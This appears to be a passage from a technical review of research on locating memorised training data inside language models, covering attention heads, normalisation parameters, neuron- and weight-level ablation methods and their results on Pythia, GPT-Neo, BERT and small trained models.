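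Eichin's team found an effective head in each of the models with up to 1 billion parameters, but found none in models with 1.4 billion or more. In the larger models, the alignment between sequences peaked in higher layers. They suggest that these models have a more refined mechanism with several copies, so removing one head is not enough to stop recall. They note that earlier researchers also stopped recall in a small GPT-Neo model by fine-tuning a single head.

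### Do different texts depend on the same heads?

Chen and colleagues' comparison suggests why one head might matter less in a larger model. In finished models, they replaced each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and measured how far the generated text departed from the memorised sequence. They then listed the most important fifth of heads for each example and for each domain, such as a type of code or prose.

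The table gives the overlap between pairs of lists, measured as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two random lists would overlap by about 11%.

| Model | Overlap within a domain | Overlap between domains | Heads important in every domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-1B | 58% | 46% | 1.56% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 70% | 17% | 0.10% |
| Pythia-12B | 68% | 15% | 0% |
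| OLMo 3 32B | 97% | 22% | 1.37% |
| StarCoder 7B | 97% | 14% | 0% |

In Pythia-1B, different domains of text rely on many of the same heads. At 2.8 billion parameters, this overlap has fallen most of the way to chance. This fits the single-head result, because removing a head that few domains share cannot stop most recall.

Chen's team interpret the heads that matter in every domain as important for memorisation itself, but this is less certain because they ranked the heads on memorised examples. A head that the model needs to write any fluent text would also rank highly on those examples. Pythia-12B and two of the larger StarCoder models have no heads that matter in every domain.

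The important heads are also at different depths in different model families. In both Pythia-12B and OLMo 2 13B, most of the widely shared heads are in the early to middle layers, but OLMo 2 13B also has some in later layers. The distribution of importance across layers is similar within a family, with an average similarity close to 0.9 for Pythia, while StarCoder differs most from the others. Menta and colleagues tested only GPT-Neo and Pythia, both trained on the Pile, so their result may not apply to other families.

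The critical attention head can differ between training runs of the same model. Li and Sreedhar trained a model with 11.5 million parameters from several random seeds for *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. Accuracy at recognising the end of a sentence peaked at 74% early in training and then fell to 24%. To find the cause, they examined two further training runs with different seeds and removed one head at a time from saved checkpoints. Each run had one critical head in the first layer, but it was head 0 in one and head 1 in the other.

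It is not surprising that the critical head had a different number in each run, because heads in a layer start from random weights and have no fixed order. Swapping two of them, along with their outgoing weights, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Both critical heads were in the first layer, which is more informative, though there were only two runs and the skill was not verbatim recall. Li and Sreedhar present the result as a source of hypotheses. It would be useful to know whether a copy of Pythia-1B trained from another seed also depends on one head in the first layer.

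### Separating attention from the MLP

If attention only helps the model retrieve a memorised sequence, the model should still be able to reproduce that sequence after some changes to attention. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) tested this in small models with one attention layer followed by an MLP. The models learned random strings of 100 zeros and ones, which have no grammar or common phrases, so the models could predict them only by memorising them.

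Each model trained on one set of strings for 40,000 steps, then on a new set for another 40,000. By the end, it had forgotten the first set. A hybrid model then combined the attention matrices from the end of training with the MLP from just before the switch. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the first set better than chance. Its attention matrices came from a model that could no longer recall those strings, so the information must have been in the earlier MLP. The reverse hybrid, with the earlier attention matrices and the final MLP, would be a useful further check.

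In a second experiment, Nguyen's team copied a model every 50 steps, froze each copy's attention and trained only its MLP on unseen strings. Later copies learned the new strings better, especially in larger models. In a third experiment, the team kept attention at zero throughout training, and the models failed to learn the strings. This shows that the models needed attention to memorise, but not that attention stored the memories.

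Nguyen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify which of 1,000 new strings a model was processing. Classifiers that used the attention output soon exceeded 80% accuracy, while those that used the MLP output stayed well below 50%. Many heads had learned to attend to fixed positions in the string, whatever its content. They conclude that attention identifies the string for the MLP, which stores what comes next. This learned attention can be reused, which helps explain why the models memorised the second set faster than the first.

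The head in Pythia-1B could play a similar role, in which case zeroing it would block access to passages that remain stored in the MLPs. This is harder to test in a model trained on real text, because it has many attention layers and MLPs in sequence, and its attention matrices could store common phrases as well as pass information along. The hybrid experiment gives a clear answer partly because its one-layer model has few components that could store the training data.

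### Training without normalisation parameters

Transformers also contain normalisation steps, which keep the vectors at a steady scale. LayerNorm, a common type, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a trained number w and adds another, b:

LayerNorm(x) = w × (x − mean) ÷ standard deviation + b

Singhal and Kim (2025), in *Impact of Layer Norm on Memorization and Generalization in Transformers*, left out w and b during training but kept the rest of the step. They did this in 13 models of two designs, which differ in where the normalisation sits:

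Pre-LN: output = x + F(LayerNorm(x))

Post-LN: output = LayerNorm(x + F(x))

Here F is an attention or MLP sublayer. GPT-Neo and most modern language models use Pre-LN, while BERT uses the older Post-LN. The researchers gave a small share of the training examples wrong labels and trained each model with and without the parameters. The table shows the results for recognising emotions in short texts, with 2% of the labels wrong.

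| Model | Parameters w and b | Test accuracy | Wrong labels reproduced | True labels given instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT (Post-LN) | Present | 91.7% | 100% | 0% |
| BERT (Post-LN) | Absent | 92.0% | 20.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-Neo (Pre-LN) | Present | 91.4% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-Neo (Pre-LN) | Absent | 84.9% | 66.9% | 16.6% |

Without the parameters, BERT memorised far fewer wrong labels and mostly gave the true ones, with no loss of accuracy on new text. GPT-Neo became worse at the task and still memorised most of the wrong labels. In both designs, leaving the parameters out of the early layers had the largest effect.

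Singhal and Kim say memorisation persists in Pre-LN models, but this overstates some of their own results. When they trained with Muon instead of Adam, GPT-Neo without its LayerNorm parameters reproduced only 32.5% of the wrong labels, not far above BERT's 25%. GPT-Neo differed more clearly from BERT in often replacing one wrong label with another and in losing about six points of test accuracy. Post-LN models have exceptions too. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, memorised the wrong labels even without these parameters.

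BERT and GPT-Neo differ in much more than the position of LayerNorm, so a better comparison is RoBERTa with a Pre-LN version of it. Without the LayerNorm parameters, standard RoBERTa memorised less and lost only a little accuracy. The Pre-LN version learned poorly and still reproduced many wrong labels.

Singhal and Kim use gradients to explain the contrast. At the input to each LayerNorm, they divide the average gradient for test examples by the average for memorised wrong labels, and find a much higher ratio in Pre-LN models. But once a model has fitted a wrong label almost perfectly, the gradient for that example is close to zero in every layer. So the ratio depends heavily on how closely each model has fitted the labels, and may be weak evidence of what LayerNorm does.

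A standard 12-layer BERT has about 37,000 w and b parameters in its layers, out of some 110 million weights. The result does not mean that w and b store the wrong labels, because the other weights could adapt to training without them. Testing whether a trained BERT stores wrong labels in w and b would require resetting both after training and seeing which answers change.

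## Can a memorised example be traced to individual neurons?

Tests of whole layers cannot pick out a few neurons scattered over many layers, so researchers also search for individual neurons. They typically pick one memorised example, score every neuron by how much it contributes to recalling that example, and switch off the highest-scoring neurons. They then check whether the model can still recall the example. They also need to test the model on other examples, because switching off enough of the network will make it fail to recall any example.

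Scoring the neurons is the hard part because there are too many combinations to test. The 524,288 MLP neurons in Pythia-6.9B form about 137 billion pairs alone. Every scoring method therefore uses a shortcut, and different shortcuts select different neurons.

### Removing units until a prediction flips

In an early search of this kind, *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels on 10% of the pictures. ResNet-9 is a convolutional network, not a transformer, so "neuron" usually means a channel, the map of activations produced by sliding one small filter across the whole picture. The word means a single unit only in fully connected layers, such as those in a transformer's MLP.

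Maini's team searched for the units behind one picture's label by removing units one at a time. At each step, they used gradients to estimate which unit's removal would raise the loss on that picture most while doing the least harm to other training pictures, then set that unit to zero. They stopped when the prediction changed. Image networks often change their answer after tiny, meaningless changes to a picture, so the team averaged each prediction over five copies of the picture with random noise added.

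They did this for 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled pictures. On average, they had to remove 5.1 units to change the prediction for a mislabelled picture and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. For more than 90% of the mislabelled pictures, fewer than ten units were enough. Removing the units for mislabelled pictures also reduced the network's accuracy on the rest of the training set less than removing those for correctly labelled ones. The units were scattered over several layers, which were much the same for both kinds of picture.

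This suggests that the network stores each wrong label in a few places, but the count also depends on how easily the answer can be changed. If a picture of a frog is labelled "truck", what the network has learned about frogs in general counts against that label, so a small loss of support for "truck" may be enough to change the answer to "frog". A correct label doesn't face this opposition, and a memorised paragraph is closer to that case because the ordinary patterns of the language support much of it.

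The same paper introduced example-tied dropout, the training scheme with reserved neurons. On CIFAR-10, turning off the reserved neurons cut accuracy on mislabelled training pictures from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training pictures also fell, from 99.9% to 90.8%, but most of the pictures the model no longer classified correctly were ambiguous, unusual or wrongly labelled in the original dataset. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 79.3% to 82.7%.

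### Memorisation scores for units in vision encoders

The greedy search needs a label that can flip. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, studied networks that train without labels, for example by learning to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture. They scored each unit, again a channel or a neuron, by how exclusively it responds to one training picture:

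UnitMem = (highest activation − average on the other pictures) ÷ (highest activation + average on the other pictures)

If a unit's activation is 9 for one picture and averages 1 for the rest, its score is (9 − 1) ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.8. A unit that responds to only one picture scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all of them scores 0. Each picture's activation is an average over randomly altered versions of that picture.

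High-scoring units appeared throughout the networks, even in the first layer, although the average score rose with depth. In the last convolutional layer of one network, the pictures that produced the highest scores also tended to score highly on a counterfactual test. When Wang and colleagues trained the same architecture with labels, most units in the later layers responded to whole classes instead of single pictures.

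As a check, they fine-tuned two units on a single picture, and both scores rose. This shows that the score can detect memorisation, but a high score can have other causes. A unit that detects bright orange will score highly if the sample contains only one bright orange picture, whether or not the network trained on it. The team also trained vision transformers with differential privacy, which limits the influence of each picture. The average score fell as the privacy guarantee became stronger, but some units still scored highly. Even the strongest guarantee they tested was fairly loose, so this is only weak evidence that some high-scoring units have not memorised anything.

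Their pruning test is harder to interpret. They removed a tenth of the units and measured how well a simple classifier could sort CIFAR-10 pictures using the network's outputs. Accuracy fell from 70.4% to 49.2% when they removed the highest-scoring units, to 56.8% for random units and to 62.6% for the lowest-scoring ones. Wang's team take this as support for their score, because earlier work found that memorisation helps these networks with new tasks. But the result also means the units they call most memorising are among the most useful in general, which one would not expect of a unit devoted to one picture.

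The counterfactual comparison can be applied directly to whole layers. In a small vision transformer, it showed that memorisation increased more across the fully connected (MLP) layers than across the attention layers. In the last block, the increases were 0.022 and 0.010 respectively, on a scale with a maximum of 1. This fits the common assumption that memorisation is found mainly in MLPs, though both increases are small.

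### Five ways to rank a language model's neurons

Chang and colleagues tested whether neuron searches work on memorised text. They compared five ways to score MLP neurons for a single passage:

- Activation size multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its outgoing vector and averages this over the continuation.
- Integrated gradients raises a layer's activations from zero to their actual values in 20 steps, and adds up how strongly the probability of the correct token responds to each neuron along the way.
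- Zero-Out sets one neuron at a time to zero and records how much the loss on the passage rises.
- Slimming attaches a multiplier between 0 and 1 to each neuron's activation and trains the multipliers.
- Hard Concrete also trains multipliers, but pushes each of them close to either 0 or 1.

The last two come from pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting the parts it needs least. In Slimming, the model's weights stay fixed and training adjusts only the multipliers to minimise

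loss on the continuation + λ × (sum of all multipliers)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty for keeping neurons switched on. The multipliers of neurons that contribute little to reproducing the passage fall towards zero, and those that stay high identify the neurons that matter for it. But Slimming leaves many multipliers at intermediate values such as 0.5, whereas the later tests switch each neuron fully on or off. Hard Concrete reduces this mismatch.

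The methods differ in computing time. For one passage in Pythia-6.9B, scoring by activation size took 0.3 seconds on a single GPU, while Zero-Out took 8.5 hours. With 500 passages to score, Chang's team did not run Zero-Out on that model.

### Planting a sentence and deleting a passage

To compare the methods, Chang's team built two tests. The first, called INJ, stores a memory in known neurons. The team took 156 sentences defining things, such as a new coronavirus variant, that became prominent in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they randomly chose either 0.1% or 1% of the neurons and trained only those neurons' outgoing vectors until the model could recite the sentence. A good method should then rank the chosen neurons highest.

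The second test, DEL, uses passages that the models memorised in ordinary training. The team collected 505 passages for each of two Pythia models, excluding repetitive text and near-duplicates. Each passage has a 32-token opening and a 48-token continuation that the model could reproduce exactly or almost exactly. For each passage, they zeroed the top-scoring neurons in every layer except the lowest, then measured token accuracy on that passage and on the other memorised passages.

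The table gives the results for Pythia-6.9B. For the INJ column, the team planted each sentence in 0.1% of the neurons and checked the 0.1% that each method ranked highest. For the DEL columns, they removed the 0.5% that each method ranked highest.

| Method | INJ: planted neurons found | DEL: accuracy lost on the target | DEL: accuracy lost on other memorised passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
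| Hard Concrete | 46.4% | 57.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Slimming | 48.5% | 48.7 points | 11.3 points |
| Integrated gradients | 29.3% | 32.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Activation size | 34.0% | 26.8 points | 8.1 points |
| Random choice | 0.1% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

All four methods did far better than chance. With Hard Concrete, removing 0.5% of the neurons erased 57.7% of the target tokens, leaving about 42% correct. A language model gets many tokens right even in text it has not memorised. In the checkpoint study, Pythia-1B predicted a little over 40% of the tokens in control sequences correctly at step 10,000. The models and texts differ, so the comparison is rough, but the model may have got many of the remaining tokens right by ordinary prediction rather than memorisation.

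The damage to other memorised passages was about a quarter as large as the damage to the target. Meanwhile, perplexity on ordinary text from the Pile rose by only 0.52, from about 15.2. The located neurons therefore seem to matter more for memorised text than for text in general, but many of them are not specific to one passage. (The comparison with ordinary text is imperfect, because perplexity and token accuracy are different measures.)

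Part of this collateral damage may come from how the pruning methods work. They search for a small set of neurons that is enough to produce the passage. This set will include neurons that store the passage and neurons the model needs to produce any fixed text, because removing either kind would raise the loss on the passage. The formula doesn't penalise selecting neurons that are useful elsewhere, whereas the score in Maini's greedy search accounted for harm to other pictures.

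Recall fell more for some passages than for others. In GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing the neurons for one mailing address also damaged recall of other addresses. The researchers found similar effects among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible, and noticed that some web pages quote from several of these. The model might use the same neurons for related passages, or Hard Concrete might not separate their neurons correctly.

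The INJ results make the second explanation plausible for at least part of the damage. When Chang's team planted a sentence in 0.1% of the neurons, more than half of Hard Concrete's top 0.1% were the wrong neurons. The method is probably not much more precise on natural memories, whose location may be less clear-cut. However, some of the neurons the team chose may contribute nothing to the sentence, in which case missing them is not really an error. Recall was higher when the team planted each sentence in fewer neurons, which fits this possibility.

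The pruning methods did best in both of Chang and colleagues' tests, but the two tests did not always rank the other methods in the same order, as the paper reports they did. In both Pythia models, when a sentence was planted in 0.1% of neurons, activation size found more of those neurons than integrated gradients did, but it was worse at erasing natural passages. Success at finding a planted memory therefore does not guarantee success at finding a natural one.

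### Why testing neurons one at a time falls short

On Pythia-2.8B, removing the top 0.5% of neurons according to Zero-Out lowered accuracy on the target by 25.9 points, compared with 53.2 for Hard Concrete, even though Zero-Out measures the effect of each neuron directly.

This can happen because the effect of removing two neurons together is not always the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Suppose the correct next token has a score of 9, with 4 from neuron A, 4 from neuron B and 1 from everything else, and the only other candidate has a score of 3.5. Removing either A or B leaves the correct token well ahead, and the loss rises by only about 0.2. Removing both puts the other candidate ahead, and the loss rises by about 2.6. Testing neurons one at a time would therefore make A and B look far less important than they are together. Chang's team believe the pruning methods work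 better because they adjust all the multipliers at once.

The team also compared removing about 300 neurons spread over 47 layers of GPT2-XL with removing the same number from a single layer. Spreading the removals erased much more of the target passage, except when the single layer was the lowest, where removal damaged all the memorised passages. They conclude that a GPT2-XL memory is distributed over many layers, which agrees with the layer-swapping results for wrong labels in fine-tuned classifiers.

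### Correct answers behind wrong labels

None of these tests shows what a neuron that stores a memorised example does. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Reason to Rote*, using small transformers trained from scratch on two tasks with known solutions. One task was four-digit addition, with 40,000 training sums. The other was answering questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which the model can do by recalling Adam's mentor and then the mentor's crush. In both tasks, 5% of the training answers were wrong.

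For example, the training data might give 3012 + 2473 as 7143, when the correct sum is 5485. The model first learned to add. By about step 4,000 it gave the correct answers to nearly all of the mislabelled sums, although it had never been trained on those correct answers. It began to give the wrong answers from its training data only after step 5,000. By the end of training it reproduced almost all of the wrong answers and still added new numbers correctly.

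To see what happened inside the model, Du's team examined the first digit of the answer with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer. In the third of the four layers, the logit lens gave the correct digit for about half of the mislabelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. After the last layer, it gave the correct digit for almost none of them and the memorised digit for almost all. So the model was still working out the correct sum and replaced it with the memorised answer near the end.

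They then compared the finished model with a checkpoint from before it had memorised the wrong answers. For each neuron, they replaced its activation in the finished model with its activation at the checkpoint on the same problem, then measured how much this weakened the memorised answer. In one example, the training data gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108, though the correct sum is 7564. The most influential neuron for this example was normally active when the sum was between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. Its activation on this problem fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards. On other problems, the neuron behaved much as before, though its pattern had become noisier.

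Du's team call such small exceptions "outlier heuristics". When they restored the early activations of whole MLP layers, the higher layers had the largest effect. The model lost much of its ability to give the memorised wrong answers, but its answers to new sums barely changed.

If large language models memorise text in a similar way, a passage may be stored as slight adjustments to neurons that mainly serve other functions, not in a neuron dedicated to it. The evidence comes from models with four or eight layers that memorised wrong answers contradicting a simple rule. An unusual paragraph contradicts no such rule, so a model might recall it without suppressing anything.

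### Information that the model does not use

The addition experiment also shows that a layer can contain information that does not determine the output. The third layer contains the correct sum, 5485, but the model answers 7143, so someone who read only that layer might mispredict the output.

A probe can supply part of the answer itself. In the addition task, a linear classifier can predict the first digit of the sum fairly well just by memorising combinations of leading digits. Du's team therefore used trained probes alongside the logit lens, which avoids this problem because it isn't trained on the task.

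Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, had already described both problems in work on grammar. They ranked neurons in multilingual versions of BERT by how much information each carries about attributes such as tense and gender. Their "neurons" are the 768 entries of the vector that passes between layers, not hidden units of an MLP. One type of probe sometimes did better with randomly chosen neurons than another did with its own top-ranked ones, so a probe's accuracy depends on the quality of the probe as well as the choice of neurons.

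They also changed the values of the selected neurons and checked whether the model's predicted words changed in the intended way. The ranking that worked best for this used no probe. It compared each neuron's average value between groups of words, such as masculine and feminine ones. This ranking had usually done worse than the other two in the probing tests, so the neurons that make an attribute easiest to read are not always the ones the model relies on.

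To show that a model uses some information, a researcher has to change that information and observe the effect. Du's team did this in the question task. For the question about Adam, they trained probes to identify the mentor from the activations, then removed the directions the probes relied on, repeating this until the probes' accuracy fell below 10%. This made correct answers to new questions much less likely, as expected, and also weakened the memorised wrong answers, though by less. Evidently the model still relied partly on the mentor's identity when giving a memorised answer, even though it could in principle have linked the whole question directly to that answer.

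The same caution applies to probes for memorised text. A classifier that identifies memorised passages from a layer's activations may be detecting a by-product of recall, such as the model's high confidence. Removing that signal might not affect recall.

### What value should replace a neuron's activation?

Removing a neuron means replacing its activation with another value, because the next step of the calculation requires a number. Researchers usually choose zero, but they can also use the neuron's average activation over many texts, its activation on an unrelated text (resampling), or its most common activation (the peak of its distribution).

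*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) compared these options on neurons inside attention heads. An attention head mixes information from several positions into a vector before a final matrix passes it on, and each entry of that vector counts as a neuron here. Unlike MLP activations, these entries do not go through a non-linear function. For most of these neurons, the values cluster around zero, but a minority have a peak elsewhere or two peaks.

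They picked half of these neurons at random and replaced their values throughout the model. The table shows how often each model's top prediction for the next token or the picture's label was correct after this change.

| Replacement | OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | ViT, a vision transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (intact model) | 55.1% | 60.1% | 80.3% |
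| Peak | 44.5% | 51.3% | 47.7% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% |
| Resampled from random tokens or pixels | 27.5% | 26.1% | 39.3% |

For Mistral, replacing the same number of neurons reduced accuracy by 9 points with one method and by 34 with another. Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that ablating a neuron removes the information it was carrying and may also give later layers an unusual combination of inputs that they can't process properly. This second effect is stronger when the replacement is far from the neuron's normal value. The choice between zero, mean and peak made little difference in these experiments, perhaps because most of the neurons are centred on zero.

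This study measured general accuracy after random removals, so it does not show whether neurons in attention heads hold memorised text. But it does mean a drop in recall after resampling is weak evidence of storage, unless the researcher has ruled out general disruption. Chang's team used only zeros, which they list as a limitation of their deletion test. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) later identified sets of connections involved in memorisation, then retested them with zeros and with two kinds of average.

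Zeroing can also miss a neuron that matters. For example, the model memorised the wrong answer to 3536 + 4028 partly by suppressing a neuron's activation from 2.07 to 0.18. Setting the activation to zero would lower it by only another 0.18 and would probably change little. Du's team found the neuron by restoring its activation to 2.07.

Antverg and Belinkov found a much larger disagreement. When they set 50 neurons linked to Spanish grammatical gender to zero in layer 2, the model predicted the wrong word only 1% of the time. Shifting the same neurons towards the average for the opposite gender raised the error rate to 49%. In 37% of all cases, the model produced the right word in the wrong gender, as intended.

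Zeroing these neurons leaves gender information elsewhere in the vector that later layers can still use, so it probably understated how much the model relied on the neurons. Shifting them adds a signal for the opposite gender. However, the shift moved the highest-ranked neuron by eight times the difference between the two averages, probably far outside its usual range, so it may have overstated that reliance.

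*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of editing a neuron to suppress a memorised text, the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*. When the researchers set a selected neuron's activation to zero, the model still continued the sentence word for word. When they kept the activation but changed the neuron's outgoing vector, the continuation changed.

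Hakimi and colleagues look for neurons that push towards the memorised token and set a target push in the opposite direction that is 20 times as strong, although the actual change can be smaller. With at most five such edits per passage, only about 24% of 634 passages memorised by a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model remained recoverable with various decoding methods. This is useful for suppressing a text, but it is weak evidence of where the model stored it, because a strong enough push from almost any suitable neuron could block a token. They do not claim to remove the underlying information.

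For memorised text, a good replacement value might be the neuron's average activation on control sequences. This would keep the neuron's normal contribution to writing similar text and remove only what is specific to the memorised passage. The conclusion would be much safer if replacing the activation with zero, with the control average and with the peak all gave the same result.

### Redundant and shared neurons

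Redundancy and sharing make it harder to trace a memorised passage to particular neurons. If several groups of neurons can each support recall, removing one group may have no effect even though the model normally uses it. If a neuron is used to recall many passages, removing it will also damage recall of the others.

There is good evidence that neurons are redundant in general. In the multilingual BERT model, Antverg and Belinkov could usually set about 400 of the 768 entries in layer 2 to zero without changing the predictions. For memorised passages, Dentan and colleagues describe earlier work in which certain tokens in the opening act as triggers. The lower layers' representations of these tokens contain information about important words in the continuation, and the model fills in the rest using its general language ability. If so, a paragraph is not stored in one place, and removing the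 neurons behind one trigger may leave the others working.

Redundancy also means that a successful search may have found only one of several sets of neurons whose removal would erase the memorised passage. Researchers could check this by repeating the search with the first set excluded. If removing a second set erased the passage equally well, neither set could count as the location of the memory.

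A neuron can contribute to several unrelated features, and setting it to zero removes all of those contributions at once. This is one reason to change what a neuron writes instead of switching it off. Another option is to reserve neurons for memorisation during training. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) does this after finding that removing located neurons from an ordinarily trained model raised the loss on repeated natural text but also harmed the model in general.

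The size of a successful deletion also matters. In Pythia-6.9B, 0.5% of the neurons in every layer but the lowest is about 2,500 neurons, or more than 50 for each of the 48 tokens in the continuation. Their incoming and outgoing vectors together contain about 20 million weights. A 48-token passage needs far less storage than that, so most of those weights must serve other purposes. The memory might occupy only a small share of each neuron's weights, which would make a search at the level of neurons too coarse to isolate it. It might also lie in patterns across many neurons, which no list of neurons would describe well.

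## Can it be traced to individual weights?

Removing one MLP neuron from Pythia-6.9B deletes about 8,000 weights, most of which probably help predict other text. Searching over single weights could identify the few that a memorised passage depends on. But there are too many weights to test one by one, so researchers rank them with a score that is faster to compute and then change the highest-ranked ones. The score can be the size of a weight's gradient, a learned mask, or the influence that training exerted through that weight.

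### Gradient size in a small GPT-Neo model

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, ranked weights by gradient in GPT-Neo 125M, a 12-layer model trained on the Pile. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of a paragraph and counted how many of the next 50 it got right before its first mistake. They classed the 442 paragraphs with all 50 right as memorised and the 12,422 with at most 10 right as non-memorised. They had discarded paragraphs with certain boilerplate keywords, but newsletter sign-ups and trademark notices remained.

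They then compared the gradients for 50 paragraphs of each kind. Gradients were smaller overall for memorised paragraphs, because the model's loss on them was already low. But a larger share of the gradient was in the lower layers for memorised text, and in the higher layers for non-memorised text. Partly memorised paragraphs fell in between. This agrees with the update accounting for Pythia, in which the loss on memorised sequences was most sensitive to the lower layers.

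To test whether the high-gradient weights matter for recall, Stoehr's team fine-tuned the model to minimise

−(loss on a memorised paragraph) + (change in predictions on non-memorised paragraphs)

The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. They left out the embeddings and biases and selected the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, about 85,000 weights going by the model sizes that Biderman and colleagues list. They then froze the rest and took ten steps with Adam.

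Training only these high-gradient weights reduced recall more than training all the model's weights did, and changed the non-memorised continuations less. Training a random 0.1% of the weights had little effect. The team also tried to replace each memorised continuation with a plausible alternative, which was harder than suppressing it. Training only the high-gradient weights worked about as well for this as training all the weights.

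The comparison with random weights is less informative than it looks. Adam's first steps move every weight by a similar amount, so weights with larger gradients change the loss more almost by definition. Most random weights have small gradients, so they would do badly whether or not the top-ranked weights stored anything. The ranking also takes little account of other text. Before any editing, the model's predictions have not changed, so the second term is at its minimum, where its gradient is zero. A ranking made at that point depends only on the memorised paragraphs.

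A large gradient also doesn't mean that deleting the weight would change the loss much. For small weights, setting one to zero changes the loss by roughly −(weight × gradient). A weight of 0.001 with a gradient of 2 ranks far above a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.1, but deleting the second would change the loss 25 times as much. Stoehr and colleagues adjusted the weights instead of deleting them, so this does not undermine their test, but it limits what we can infer about storage from the ranking.

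### A head that attends to rare words

The largest gradients for memorised paragraphs were in the value matrix of attention head 2 in layer 1 (counting from zero). To find out what this head does, Stoehr's team ranked the tokens of each opening from rarest to most common and measured how much attention each head paid to each rank. Head 2's attention had a correlation of −0.97 with frequency, so it attended mostly to rare words such as "Washington" and "Subscribe".

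Rare words also affect the output. In one newsletter notice, replacing the word "email" with a random token made the model get 45 of the continuation's 50 tokens wrong, although the word came about 20 tokens before it began. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model might combine a paragraph's rare words into a signature and use it to look up the rest.

If that is right, the head helps to identify the paragraph, and the text could be stored elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues found this split between attention and the MLP in their one-layer models. In GPT-Neo it remains a hypothesis, and the evidence that the head is involved is mixed. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another, pointed to other components. The 85,000 weights fine-tuned in the GPT-Neo study came from the whole network, although Eichin and colleagues cite the study as showing that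 fine-tuning one head can stop recall.

### Learning which weights to delete

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, compared 17 ways of reducing memorisation. Their most successful method, BalancedSubnet, learns a mask of which weights to delete. Every weight starts with a random score. At each step the method sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, runs the model on a mixture of memorised and other sequences, and adjusts the scores. It never trains the weights themselves. Because a weight is either deleted or kept, a tiny change in its score usually has no effect and so gives no gradient. The method therefore computes gradients as if the score acted smoothly, a technique called a straight-through estimator.

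The scores change so as to minimise

−(1 − c) × (loss on memorised sequences) + c × (loss on other sequences)

where c sets how much the other sequences count. Suppose that c is 0.7 and that deleting weight A raises the loss on memorised text by 2 and on other text by 1. Deleting weight B raises the loss on memorised text by 1 and leaves other text alone. Deleting A changes the total by −0.6 + 0.7 = +0.1, and deleting B changes it by −0.3, so the method prefers B. A simpler version called Subnet, which has no second term, would prefer A.

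Sakarvadia's team developed the method on TinyMem, a set of GPT-2-style models with 0.4 to 9.6 million parameters. They planted errors in a small part of the training data. For instance, one copy of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 might end in 11 instead. The rule gives 12, so a model that answers 11 has memorised the error. The table shows the results for two four-layer models.

| Training data | Planted errors reproduced, before and after | General ability, before and after |
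| --- | --- | --- |
| Number sequences | 34.7%, 0.06% | Accuracy 97.0%, 96.1% |
| Wikipedia text | 13.1%, 0% | Perplexity 56.9, 57.2 |

On the Wikipedia model, zeroing whole neurons with the Zero-Out method removed the planted errors equally well and left perplexity at 57.3, so working with single weights gained almost nothing. It helped more with a planted trigger, a token after which the model had learned to repeat one fixed token. BalancedSubnet removed this behaviour completely but raised perplexity from 63.2 to 71.9, while all five neuron methods left the behaviour intact. A trigger is closer to a simple rule than to a memorised passage, so the planted errors are the more relevant test.

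### Weights against neurons in Pythia

The same team then applied these methods to Pythia, using the 505 memorised passages per model that Chang and colleagues had collected. A passage counted as recited if the model reproduced 40 tokens exactly after a 32-token opening. They measured perplexity on 1,632 random sequences from the Pile. These are the results for the finished Pythia-6.9B:

| Method | What it removes | Passages still recited | Perplexity |
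| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | 89.3% | 19.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | Weights | 6.5% | 22.7 |
| Subnet | Weights | 3.2% | 29.4 |
| Greedy search | Weights | 1.4% | 34.6 |
| Activation size | Neurons | 7.1% | 25.5 |
| Hard Concrete | Neurons | 13.7% | 27.0 |
| Slimming | Neurons | 58.0% | 20.1 |

BalancedSubnet cut the number of recited passages from 451 to 33 in about four minutes, while the greedy search took ten hours. On Pythia-2.8B it cut the number from 270 to 46, and perplexity rose only from 22.0 to 23.0. It worked about as well on checkpoints from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through training.

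Sakarvadia and colleagues credit part of this success to the finer unit, since weights allow more precise deletions than neurons. The table gives only weak support for that. Subnet also deletes single weights, but it raised perplexity more than two of the neuron methods that left under 14% of the passages intact. What separates BalancedSubnet from Subnet is the term that protects other text, and none of the neuron methods had such a term. Adding it to Hard Concrete would show how much of the advantage comes from the unit and how much from the objective. (The greedy search also tries to protect other text, but it was too slow to tune on these models.)

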